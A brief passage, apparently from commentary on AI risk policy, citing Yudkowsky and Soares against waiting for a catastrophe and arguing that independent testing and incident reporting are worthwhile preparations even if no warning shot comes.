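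Yudkowsky and Soares advise against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe". Some preparations for a warning shot, such as setting up independent tests and incident reporting, would be useful even if one never came. Relying on a treaty that governments would sign only after a disaster is much riskier.
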